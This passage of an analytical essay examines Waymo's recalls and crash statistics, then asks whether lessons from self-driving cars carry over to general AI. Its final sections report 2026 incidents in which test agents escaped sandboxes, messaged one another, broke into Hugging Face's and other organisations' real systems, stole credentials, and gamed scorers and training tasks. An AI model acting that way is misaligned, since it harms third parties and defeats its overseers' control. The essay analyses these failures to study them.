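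In November 2026, federal regulators at NHTSA opened a *recall query* (RQ26006) to determine whether the recall remedy was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that quotes the agency's filing, gives the opening date as 6 November. The filing states that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the remedy. The total is confidential.

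The remedy may have reduced the number of incidents per month even though most incidents happened after it. The affected software was in wide use for about two months of school before Waymo finished replacing it, and another eight or nine months of school passed before the query. If NHTSA's count covers both periods and the remedy cut the monthly number of incidents by two-thirds, nearly 60% of the incidents would still have happened afterwards.

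Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026. If the incidents also stopped in March, the later ones all happened within about four months, and a majority would mean that the monthly number had fallen by less than half. But the police don't issue a citation for every incident, and a growing fleet encounters more buses. Outsiders can't calculate how much safer the software became without the confidential totals and the number of buses the cars encountered.

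The incidents after the remedy show that either the cause Waymo found in October was not the only one that mattered or the remedy did not fully remove it. The remote worker's error in January is one established example of another cause. The recall query is still only a set of questions and has not found that the remedy failed.

### Slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and kept going. Waymo told NHTSA that entering such water could lead to a loss of control, and it recalled 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems.

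Training on more pictures of floods might not have changed the result, because the car had detected the danger. Slowing down is often sensible when a car can't tell how serious a hazard is, because it gives the sensors more time and makes any collision less severe, but it doesn't make deep water safe to enter. On a faster road, another driver may hit a stopped car from behind, but Waymo has not publicly said whether this risk influenced the design.

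Flooding is a foreseeable hazard for a car operating in Texas. Waymo appears to have had some flood precautions before the incident, because it called its new limits "additional" restrictions. The engineers only needed a rule for water the car had judged possibly impassable.

Waymo's map changes and the weather limits it imposed on the day of the incident keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding is more likely. They prevent some encounters with deep water but do not change how the software responds to it. This interim remedy therefore depends on people predicting where water will collect, but a blocked drain can flood a road that has never flooded before.

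Despite the restrictions, Waymo's cars were still entering flooded streets in May, so the company paused service in Georgia and Texas, CBS News reports. When Waymo filed the recall on 6 May, it was still developing a permanent remedy and gave no completion date.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Pierre Kreitmann, one of Waymo's software engineering directors, said at the launch that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. Both later caused trouble, and his remark is good evidence that this was foreseeable because he made it before the incidents and named only a few hazards.

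NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) first describes problems in Phoenix, where one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and entered construction zones that road authorities had planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

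Waymo said that in some of the May incidents its software may have failed to recognise a construction zone, and that in some it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The filing does not identify those hazards, but a car might, for example, drive between two cones to avoid a slow vehicle. Teaching the software to recognise more cones won't prevent this if it still ranks the slow vehicle as the greater danger. As with the school buses, engineers have to test what the car does when two reasonable aims conflict.

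Cars with the same software tend to repeat each other's errors, as they did in the power cut, so once one Waymo car had entered a closed lane, others could be expected to do the same. An operator who learned of the first error quickly could have kept the other cars away without understanding why the software had failed.

Waymo suspended freeway driving again in May and decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles. The updated software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority, and slow the car if it might already be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote workers to help a car that had entered a zone. It began resuming freeway service on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June.

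The incidents started again on 5 November 2026, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a freeway in San Francisco. Kelety (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* that the DMV banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways the following week, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions.

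The DMV said that the November incidents happened after Waymo took corrective action over the May ones. That action may still have prevented many other entries into closures, but this can't be checked because neither the DMV nor Waymo has published how many closures the cars handled correctly. The regulator did not find the fix reliable enough, and California's ban will remain until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problems. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company restricted freeway driving in all its US markets.

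## What accident rates can and cannot predict

An insurer needs to know how many of its customers will crash, not which ones. If drivers crash independently of one another, an insurer that expects 100 crashes in a year will usually see between 80 and 120. The same reasoning gives the strongest reply to people who call self-driving cars unpredictable. Waymo can measure how often its cars hurt people, even though nobody could have predicted which school bus a car would pass or which flooded road it would enter. When its fleet was driving about 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that it was preventing roughly one serious-injury crash every eight days, although nobody can identify which crashes it prevented.

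On its safety data page, Waymo uses its crash rate to address whether its cars can handle everything a human driver meets in a lifetime. Waymo argues that its cars could not crash so much less often than people do if they failed in many of those situations. This is a good answer to the strong form of the claim about situations, provided that Waymo has driven enough miles to measure the rate and that future miles resemble past ones.

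### The miles needed to support a claim

Suppose that a car has the same small chance *R* of a fatal crash on every mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *R*)ⁿ, which is very close to $e^{-Rn}$. Testers who want to claim with confidence *C* that the true rate is below *R* need a test that a car with rate *R* would pass with a probability of only 1 − *C*. Setting $e^{-Rn}$ equal to 1 − *C* gives

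$$n=\frac{-\ln(1-C)}{R}$$

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The distance is about 275 million miles, which is −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, divided by the death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover it.

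Even a safe car will often fail this test. A car as safe as the average human driver has a 5% chance of passing, a car twice as safe has a 22% chance, and a car ten times as safe has a 74% chance. A single death during the test raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Small improvements take far longer to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a car with a death rate 20% below the human rate would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement at 95% confidence. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so demonstrating a 20% reduction in injuries would take 161 million miles.

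The calculation treats all miles alike. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, on a mailing list for safety engineers, Thomas (2016) pointed out that the comparison holds only if the cars meet the same range of conditions as the human drivers, and equally often.

Kalra and Paddock also assumed that nobody knows anything about the car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a later post on the same list, objects that no company would put a car on the road without other grounds for confidence, and that the miles driven only add to those grounds. For example, suppose a new car's death rate is either a fifth of the human rate or twice the human rate, and the car then drives 100 million miles without a death. Engineers who had given the lower rate a 90% chance should now give it 98%, while sceptics who had given it 10% should now give it 44%. Reasonable people can therefore still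 disagree widely after seeing the same record, and the post warns that strong claims remain hard to prove.

Simulated traffic with extra dangerous manoeuvres can reduce the mileage needed to estimate a crash rate. Liu and colleagues used such traffic to test the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe and estimated about 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. They also found that it stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a previously unknown fault that its developers then fixed. Ordinary testing would soon have revealed such a high crash rate, so the method would be more valuable for a system close to human performance. Its estimates are reliable only if the simulated traffic is realistic. Here, simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records.

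### Waymo's record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault. It reports 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, 82% fewer that caused any reported injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag opened in any vehicle.

The first figure is based on very few crashes. Waymo's percentages imply about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo calculates its 95% confidence intervals with a standard method for counts of rare events. Applied to 3 crashes, that method gives a range of 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%, treating the human figure as exact. For crashes with any injury, the counts are about 183 for Waymo and 1,024 for human drivers, and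 the range is much narrower, from 79% to 85%.

The reductions differ a lot between types of crash. These are the main types that caused an injury:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Between vehicles moving sideways | 68 | 12 |
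| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, but the counts don't show which vehicle hit which. A car can do little to avoid being hit from behind, though it may make such a crash more likely by braking unexpectedly.

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on the same kinds of road in those counties, excluding freeways. It includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the result doesn't show that Waymo's cars drive better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo weights the human rate towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, but it lacks the data to adjust for the time of day. Its page also describes a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, done by the reinsurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo. Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than people driving recent models.

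Human drivers don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Counting crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for Waymo would also distort the comparison. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so human drivers would look almost twice as safe as they are.

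Waymo's analysts produced these results, although they used crash reports that federal rules require, published the data, and took their methods from peer-reviewed papers. The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS removed duplicate reports and incidents that weren't crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

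The close agreement on injuries makes it unlikely that Waymo's result depends on the company's choices about which crashes to count, though IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Waymo's rate for all reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS concluded that the cars are safer on a limited scale but that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

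These counts leave out some harm. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of 78 serious crashes, describes an SUV driver who entered a freeway, tried to get around a Waymo car and hit a pickup truck. The pickup broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison excludes this crash because it covers only surface streets. It also excludes any crash in which nothing touches the Waymo car, and police data exclude the equivalent crashes for human drivers, so neither rate includes a collision that a car causes between two others without being hit.

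The reported reductions have changed little between updates. An earlier update gave reductions of 92% for serious injuries, 83% for airbag deployments and 82% for any injury, and Waymo (2026) reported 94%, 82% and 82% for 220 million miles up to March 2026. But each update includes all the earlier miles. If the injury rate had doubled during the 51 million miles that followed, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%. A stable overall figure is therefore weak evidence about the safety of the latest software.

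### Whether the record supports a claim about deaths

The data don't yet support a claim about deaths, and Waymo agrees that it has too few miles for one. At the 2013 death rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so Waymo has almost reached the minimum mileage that Kalra and Paddock calculated. But that minimum applies only if nobody has died in a crash with a Waymo car, and Waymo's public summary groups deaths with serious injuries. Waymo also leaves a crash out of that category until it has the police report.

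The human death rate of 1.09 covers freeways, motorcycles and trucks, while Waymo's figures come from city streets, so it isn't the right comparison either. It also changes over time, and has fallen from 1.73 in 1994.

The large reduction in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, because many of the same crashes cause both. Waymo also reports that it simulated its software in fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. However, a study of human drivers' crashes can't include those that only a driverless car would cause, such as one in which the car drives on with a pedestrian underneath.

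### Why Tesla's robotaxis have no comparable rate

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car. Outsiders can't compare its safety record with Waymo's, because companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage. Ten injury crashes would be worse than the human average in Waymo's cities if they happened over 1 million miles, but excellent over 100 million. According to IIHS, Waymo is the only company that voluntarily reports its driverless mileage.

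A crash rate measured with a Tesla employee ready to intervene is also hard to compare, because it reflects both the car and the employee. It may be lower than the rate the car would have alone, because the employee prevents crashes, or higher if Tesla used employees mainly where it trusted the software least. IIHS had the same problem with Waymo and excluded 25 supervised crashes from its calculation.

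Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla Model 3 with the company's Full Self-Driving software on a closed track. It passed the tests for both skills they tried, one involving another vehicle and the other a pedestrian or similar road user. They describe this as a demonstration of their method, and two skills are far too few to estimate a crash rate.

### Judging the Santa Monica collision

Even when the crash rate is well known, people have to judge individual crashes. On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026) quotes Waymo's account that the child suddenly came out from behind a double-parked SUV and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her.

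According to CBT News, Waymo claimed that in a peer-reviewed computer model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph instead of 6. If both drivers brake at 7 m/s², the limit in Uber's test car, this difference means that the computer began braking about 0.3 seconds before the modelled human, which is a believable advantage.

The model starts with both drivers travelling at 17 mph, however, and the more important question may be whether the car should have been going that fast. Over a given distance, equally hard braking reduces the square of the speed by the same amount. On Waymo's figures, the reduction was

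$$17^2-6^2=253$$

The square of 15 is only 225, so a car that began braking at the same point from 15 mph would have stopped before reaching the girl. A human who had already slowed to 10 mph because of the children nearby would also have stopped in time, even after reacting 0.3 seconds later than Waymo's car. A slower car would also have arrived a moment later, when the girl would have moved. Whether Waymo's car did better than a human therefore depends on which human driver it is compared with. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Riggs, a researcher at the University of San Francisco, notes that many people exceed the speed limit in school zones and says that a faster collision would have been much more severe.

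Federal investigators at NHTSA are examining whether, before the girl appeared, the car was showing appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, including whether it kept to the speed limit. They are also examining what it did after the impact. The agency's *ODI Resume* (2026) records that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from 3 March, places the crash in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. Its description of the traffic also differs from Waymo's. Video showed five vehicles queuing at a stop sign, and the girl got out of the fifth and ran between it and the SUV in front. A queue outside a school at drop-off time is a strong sign that children may get out of the cars.

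Newton argues in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* that the car had probably been speeding moments earlier, inside the 15 mph zone. That is possible, but a gentle acceleration of less than 1 m/s² could also have taken the car from 15 mph at the edge of the zone to 17 mph before it had to brake. The car's speed record should show which happened. Newton also says the NTSB concluded that the car had not behaved recklessly, but the board's preliminary account contains neither that conclusion nor a probable cause.

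NHTSA also asked whether the software treats school zones differently in different places, but Waymo's answer is blank in the public copy of its reply. Reuters mentioned the investigation in November 2026 but reported no outcome.

A collision like this adds one to Waymo's count of pedestrian injuries, which is far lower than human drivers would have produced. But that count covers every street and every hour of the day. A fleet could drive too fast past schools and still have an excellent overall record, because miles near schools at drop-off time are a small share of the total.

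### When the mix of miles changes

An average rate can also mislead when a fleet starts to meet dangerous conditions more often. Suppose that 1% of a fleet's miles carry fifty times the normal risk, perhaps because of heavy rain or complicated roadworks. The average risk, as a multiple of the normal risk, is

$$0.99\times1+0.01\times50=1.49$$

If the company expands and the dangerous share rises to 10%, the average becomes 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 50 = 5.9. The crash rate almost quadruples, although the car drives as well as before in each kind of condition.

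| Dangerous share of miles | Average risk | Share of crashes on dangerous miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.05 | 5% |
| 1% | 1.49 | 34% |
| 5% | 3.45 | 72% |
| 10% | 5.9 | 85% |

A company that knew the risk of each kind of mile and the future mix of miles could calculate the new average beforehand. Waymo does something similar when it weights the human crash rate by neighbourhood. The adjustment matters because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on its San Francisco routes and 1.95 on its Phoenix routes.

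But estimating the risk of each kind of mile takes a lot of data. Conditions that make up 1% of Waymo's driving account for about 2.7 million miles, which may be enough to estimate injuries roughly but is far too little to estimate deaths. There is no data for conditions the cars haven't met. The cities in Waymo's comparison get little or no snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The injury rate on surface streets also didn't indicate how the cars would behave at freeway closures.

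An accident rate measured in some cities may still hold in a new one. In Atlanta, a recent addition to the comparison, Waymo's cars had 0.81 injury crashes per million miles, close to their average of 0.67 and far below the human rate of 6.44. The Atlanta rate is based on only about seven crashes, but human drivers would have had more than 50 over the same distance. This is encouraging evidence for expansion to similar cities, but not to cities with winters like Minneapolis's.

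New software can change the accident rate even if the roads stay the same, as the school-bus failures after an update showed. Waymo pools crashes from all its software versions because dividing the miles by version would leave too few for a reliable comparison. It relies on tests before release to decide whether each new version is safe.

### Accidents that strike many at once

Two hypothetical fleets have 10,000 cars each. In the first, each car has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of crashing on any day. In the second, the cars share a flaw that gives a 1-in-10,000 chance each day that all of them will crash together, and they never crash otherwise. Both fleets average one crashed car a day in the long run.

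After a year, the first fleet will have had about 365 crashes, and its owner will know the rate quite well. The second fleet has a 96% chance of a perfect record:

$$0.9999^{365}\approx 0.96$$

The second fleet's owner would see no crashes and might conclude that it was far safer than the first. The cars' many millions of miles are little help in finding a shared flaw. Such a flaw affects every car on the same day, so each day counts as one trial, not 10,000. Doubling the fleet would double the damage without making the flaw easier to detect.

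Under the formula for test miles, the owner would need about 300 years without such a disaster to claim with 95% confidence that its yearly chance is below 1 in 100. The cars and their software would also have to stay the same throughout.

Small accidents can predict a large one only when both have the same cause. A fleet that often brakes late, for instance, will probably have some severe rear-end crashes as well as many minor ones. Years of claims for kitchen fires help insurers predict next year's kitchen fires, but they don't help predict an earthquake, which has a different cause and can damage thousands of houses in one morning.

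Kalra and Paddock also mention possible crashes caused by cyberattacks. Someone who took control of thousands of cars could cause more deaths in an hour than the fleet had caused in its history, and the fleet's record of avoiding cyclists would not help predict the chance of such an attack. An attacker can also wait until the fleet is large or an update introduces a weakness, so a long period without attacks is weaker evidence of future safety than a long period without fires.

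The San Francisco power cut was a mild case of many cars failing at once. Waymo's comparison counts injuries and airbag deployments, so its results would barely change after an evening when stalled cars blocked the streets without hitting anyone, even if they made an ambulance arrive too late.

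## Whether the lessons from cars carry over to general AI

Self-driving cars are one of the few kinds of AI system with a long public record of failures, so people use them as a guide to how other AI systems will behave. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former safety adviser at NHTSA, does this in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023). She points out that a car's software and a chatbot both use patterns in their training data to predict what should come next, whether a steering movement or a word. She argues that because developers can't model every possibility, it is extremely hard to foresee how either can fail.

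The argument from cars to general AI has these steps:

1. A self-driving car has a narrow task, and companies have tested it heavily.
2. Such cars still fail in conditions that their makers did not handle.
3. General AI systems have broader tasks and more varied deployment contexts.
4. So people will find the failures of general AI systems harder to anticipate.

### A narrow task in an open world

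Driving is a narrow task because a car can do little more than steer, brake and accelerate. But a self-driving car can meet situations on the street that its designers didn't foresee, so it has more in common with a general AI system than its few actions suggest.

Even away from the road, an AI tool with a narrow task and good test results can fail in use. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool that the company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so its accuracy in the tests came partly from doctors' own suspicions.

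Cars have had so much testing partly because they are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor compare them with AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Cars improved through a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and driving again, but this took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads. Developers have released some general systems after much less thorough testing. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because nobody had expected users to continue for more than a few turns. A failure like that may come from the system's breadth or from a lack of testing, and a comparison with cars can't show which.

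Carmakers could have foreseen most of the conditions they failed to handle in the crashes and recalls described earlier, including jaywalkers, crossing trucks, school buses and floods. Cummings adds the example of a Cruise car that hit the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. Its software had estimated where the bus ended from the length of an ordinary bus, and discarded the lidar data that showed the right position. This was foreseeable too, because a company can find out which kinds of bus a city uses.

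Cummings's best candidate for a failure nobody anticipated is *phantom braking*, in which a car suddenly brakes hard for no obvious reason. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it from owners of two Tesla models. But Uber had added its one-second braking delay years earlier because of false alarms, so at least one company had anticipated the general problem, even if nobody could predict when a particular car would brake.

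The crash record is therefore better evidence that companies overlook hazards they could have found than that the hazards were impossible to find. This objection weakens the argument as stated, but it doesn't suggest that general AI is safe. If companies overlook school buses when their product only has to drive, they will probably overlook more hazards when customers can use the product for almost anything.

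What people let a general system do determines how broad its context is. *Keep the Future Human* treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as separate properties. A robotaxi is very autonomous but not very general. A chatbot that only answers questions is general, but a person decides what to do with each answer. The comparison with cars applies most directly to AI agents, which are both autonomous and general.

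Breadth also makes it harder to tell whether an action is harmful. When a car hits a pedestrian, the harm is plain. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a model that writes a persuasive email, which could be marketing or part of a fraud. The text may be the same in both cases, so testers who see only the email can't tell which it is, and the model may not have the information to distinguish them either.

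### Whether broad competence helps with new situations

A general system may meet more unfamiliar situations than a car and still fail less often, if it handles them better. Suppose a narrow system meets 100 unfamiliar situations a month and mishandles 20% of them, while a general system meets 1,000 and mishandles 1%. The narrow system would fail 20 times a month and the general one 10 times.

The general system's ten failures could still be harder to anticipate, because its designers have ten times as many situations to consider and the system already handles most of the ones they would think of. Failures could therefore become both rarer and harder to foresee. For a developer, the important question is how much damage the remaining failures do.

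In 2023, Cummings doubted that language models would cope with novelty at all. She wrote that neural networks struggle when the world doesn't match their training data, and that language models can't judge whether their own estimates are good enough. The models have changed a great deal since then, and in 2026 several of them met a situation that neither they nor their developers expected. The records of their reasoning show how they interpreted it.

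### Test agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company intended each agent to work alone on an isolated virtual computer with no internet access, and to be able to install software only through a service that OpenAI ran. OpenAI had tested this arrangement, but the service had flaws that nobody had discovered, and the agents used it to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

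Some of the tasks may also have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents rarely gave up on these 198, which made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The three outside researchers, two from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. Most of their work covered 7 to 13 July, so they can't say much about what happened before or after.

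The agents were also wrong about how they were being scored. They had already found a way to produce the answer to any task, but expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack gained them nothing.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

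OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Anthropic's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments.

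In the most serious case, Claude took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it released harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company it had no information about. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything. The earliest incident happened in April, about three months before Anthropic found it.

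Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A developer who checked 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had a 96% chance of missing all six. But four of the six came from the same exercise, so someone who knew which exercise to check would have found the problem much sooner.

The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that its target was real in all four of its runs and continued each time. Claude Mythos 5 worked out early that if it was on the real internet, its plan would be a real attack and would be wrong. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. The newest, a research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped.

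This is some evidence that broader competence helps AI systems handle new situations. A car's software doesn't check whether the street is real, while all three of Anthropic's models produced reasoning about something like that question. But Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from the three incidents, which were not a controlled comparison, and even the newest model went further than the company wanted before it stopped. Mythos 5's reasoning also produced an elaborate argument for the wrong answer.

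A system can also recognise a problem and still respond wrongly. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents realised the attack on Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the group. The Waymo car showed a similar fault in a much simpler form when it detected deep water and only slowed down.

### Which of these failures people could have foreseen

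The incidents are a more direct test of the argument than any crash, because they involve general systems in a context that differed from what the developers had assumed. The main differences were:

| What the developer expected | What was different | Whether the developer could have foreseen it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test machines were offline | They had internet access | Yes, by checking the connection |
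| An invented target company existed only in the exercise | A real website used the same name | Yes, by searching for the name |
| OpenAI's agents could not communicate | They left messages in a shared service | Yes, by late May, when an internal team saw it |
| Agents would stay within the rules on tasks they could not solve | Many looked for ways to cheat | Largely, because cheating on tests was a known problem |
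| OpenAI's software service kept agents off the internet | It had undiscovered flaws | Not the particular flaws, but complex software often has some |
| Agents on separate tasks would work separately | About 700 joined one attack | Probably not on this scale |

Anthropic's failures were foreseeable. The company says that careful checks of every route to the internet, or live monitoring of the tests, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' aims. Writing for the security company Sophos, McKerchar goes further in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, arguing that in both companies' cases the outcome depended on the same basic precautions people have relied on for three decades.

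OpenAI had more warning than Anthropic. On 8 May, an agent with an impossible task tried to reach the internet and failed. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded, and around then an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using the shared service to communicate, and the staff on duty advised that nobody needed to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them should have led it to respond earlier.

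OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. The company had some information about each of these. ExploitGym's creators had said that part of the test might be impossible, OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate, and one of its teams had seen the messages. As with Uber in Tempe, several people knew about parts of the danger, but apparently nobody combined what they knew. The leaders who dealt with a security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the agents' messages were.

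The scale of the cooperation is a better example of something nobody foresaw. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, lists five things she had wrong when she began. She had expected a few agents that broke out separately, and had assumed they wanted the answers to their tasks. She had not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Cotra works on AI risk professionally and already knew that an attack had happened, so her surprise is fairly good evidence that few people would have predicted these details beforehand. However, she had little public information to go on, and someone inside OpenAI who had read the messages in May might have guessed better.

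The incidents therefore support part of the argument's conclusion. People could have foreseen that agents under test might reach real systems, and simple checks would have prevented Anthropic's cases. The specific actions OpenAI's agents took once they could communicate were much harder to foresee, and harder than anything a car did in the crashes and recalls. Both companies were also testing how well their models could hack and had removed safeguards that customers' versions have, so the incidents can't show how often an agent in ordinary use would do anything similar.

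### Boundaries, strategies and copies

A robotaxi has an operational design domain that its maker, regulator and the public can discuss. When Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes, California could ban them from freeways, and the meaning of the ban was clear to everyone. A general AI system has no agreed equivalent. A company can state that a model is not for medical advice, but a user can ask for advice about a "character" with chest pains, and the boundary then depends on how the model interprets the request. Cummings wants regulators to define reasonable operating boundaries for systems that use AI. That is much easier for a system that reads X-rays than for one that takes instructions in plain English about any subject.

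The agents in OpenAI's test were clearly not supposed to use the internet, but they found a way to get online. A robotaxi may cross a boundary by mistake, as when it fails to recognise a row of cones, but searching for a gap in the cones would not help it do its task better. An agent that has to find an answer may do better if it gets past the boundary, so the boundary becomes another obstacle to its goal.

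Training can encourage this without anyone intending it. OpenAI discovered after the incident that it had rewarded similar behaviour while training the main model. In one task, it asked an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent found a way to get the original, copied it and received a high score, which made such behaviour more likely. OpenAI later found in a review that such cheating had increased during training. As with the models that gave harmful advice after training on flawed code, training changed the model's behaviour well beyond the training tasks.

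Unintended strategies are an old problem. OpenAI, like Narayanan and Kapoor, mentions a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling endlessly to hit the same targets, because this scored more points than finishing the race. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that agents trained to pursue a single score in this way will be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings. The agents in July were both ineffective and dangerous, since they gained nothing on the test and still broke into another company's servers.

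Like robotaxis, general AI systems run as many copies. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars sent requests for help faster than remote staff could answer them, according to Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*. But the cars didn't deliberately make one another's difficulties worse or share ideas about what to do.

OpenAI's agents did share ideas. Once one found a way into Hugging Face, others could use it without rediscovering it. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. A test of a single agent would therefore have underestimated what 700 could do. When the attack grew, 533 agents were active on the message board, and more than 90% of them quickly joined the attack.

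But copies don't always behave the same way. Some agents read the messages, judged that the others were behaving unethically, and left. A few tried to stop the transfer of private data. This didn't prevent the attack, which needed only some of the agents to continue.

### The case that people can correct failures as they appear

Repeated correction has worked fairly well for cars. Some of Waymo's fixes were incomplete, but its injury rate is still far below that of human drivers, and the company and the public could recover from all of its mistakes.

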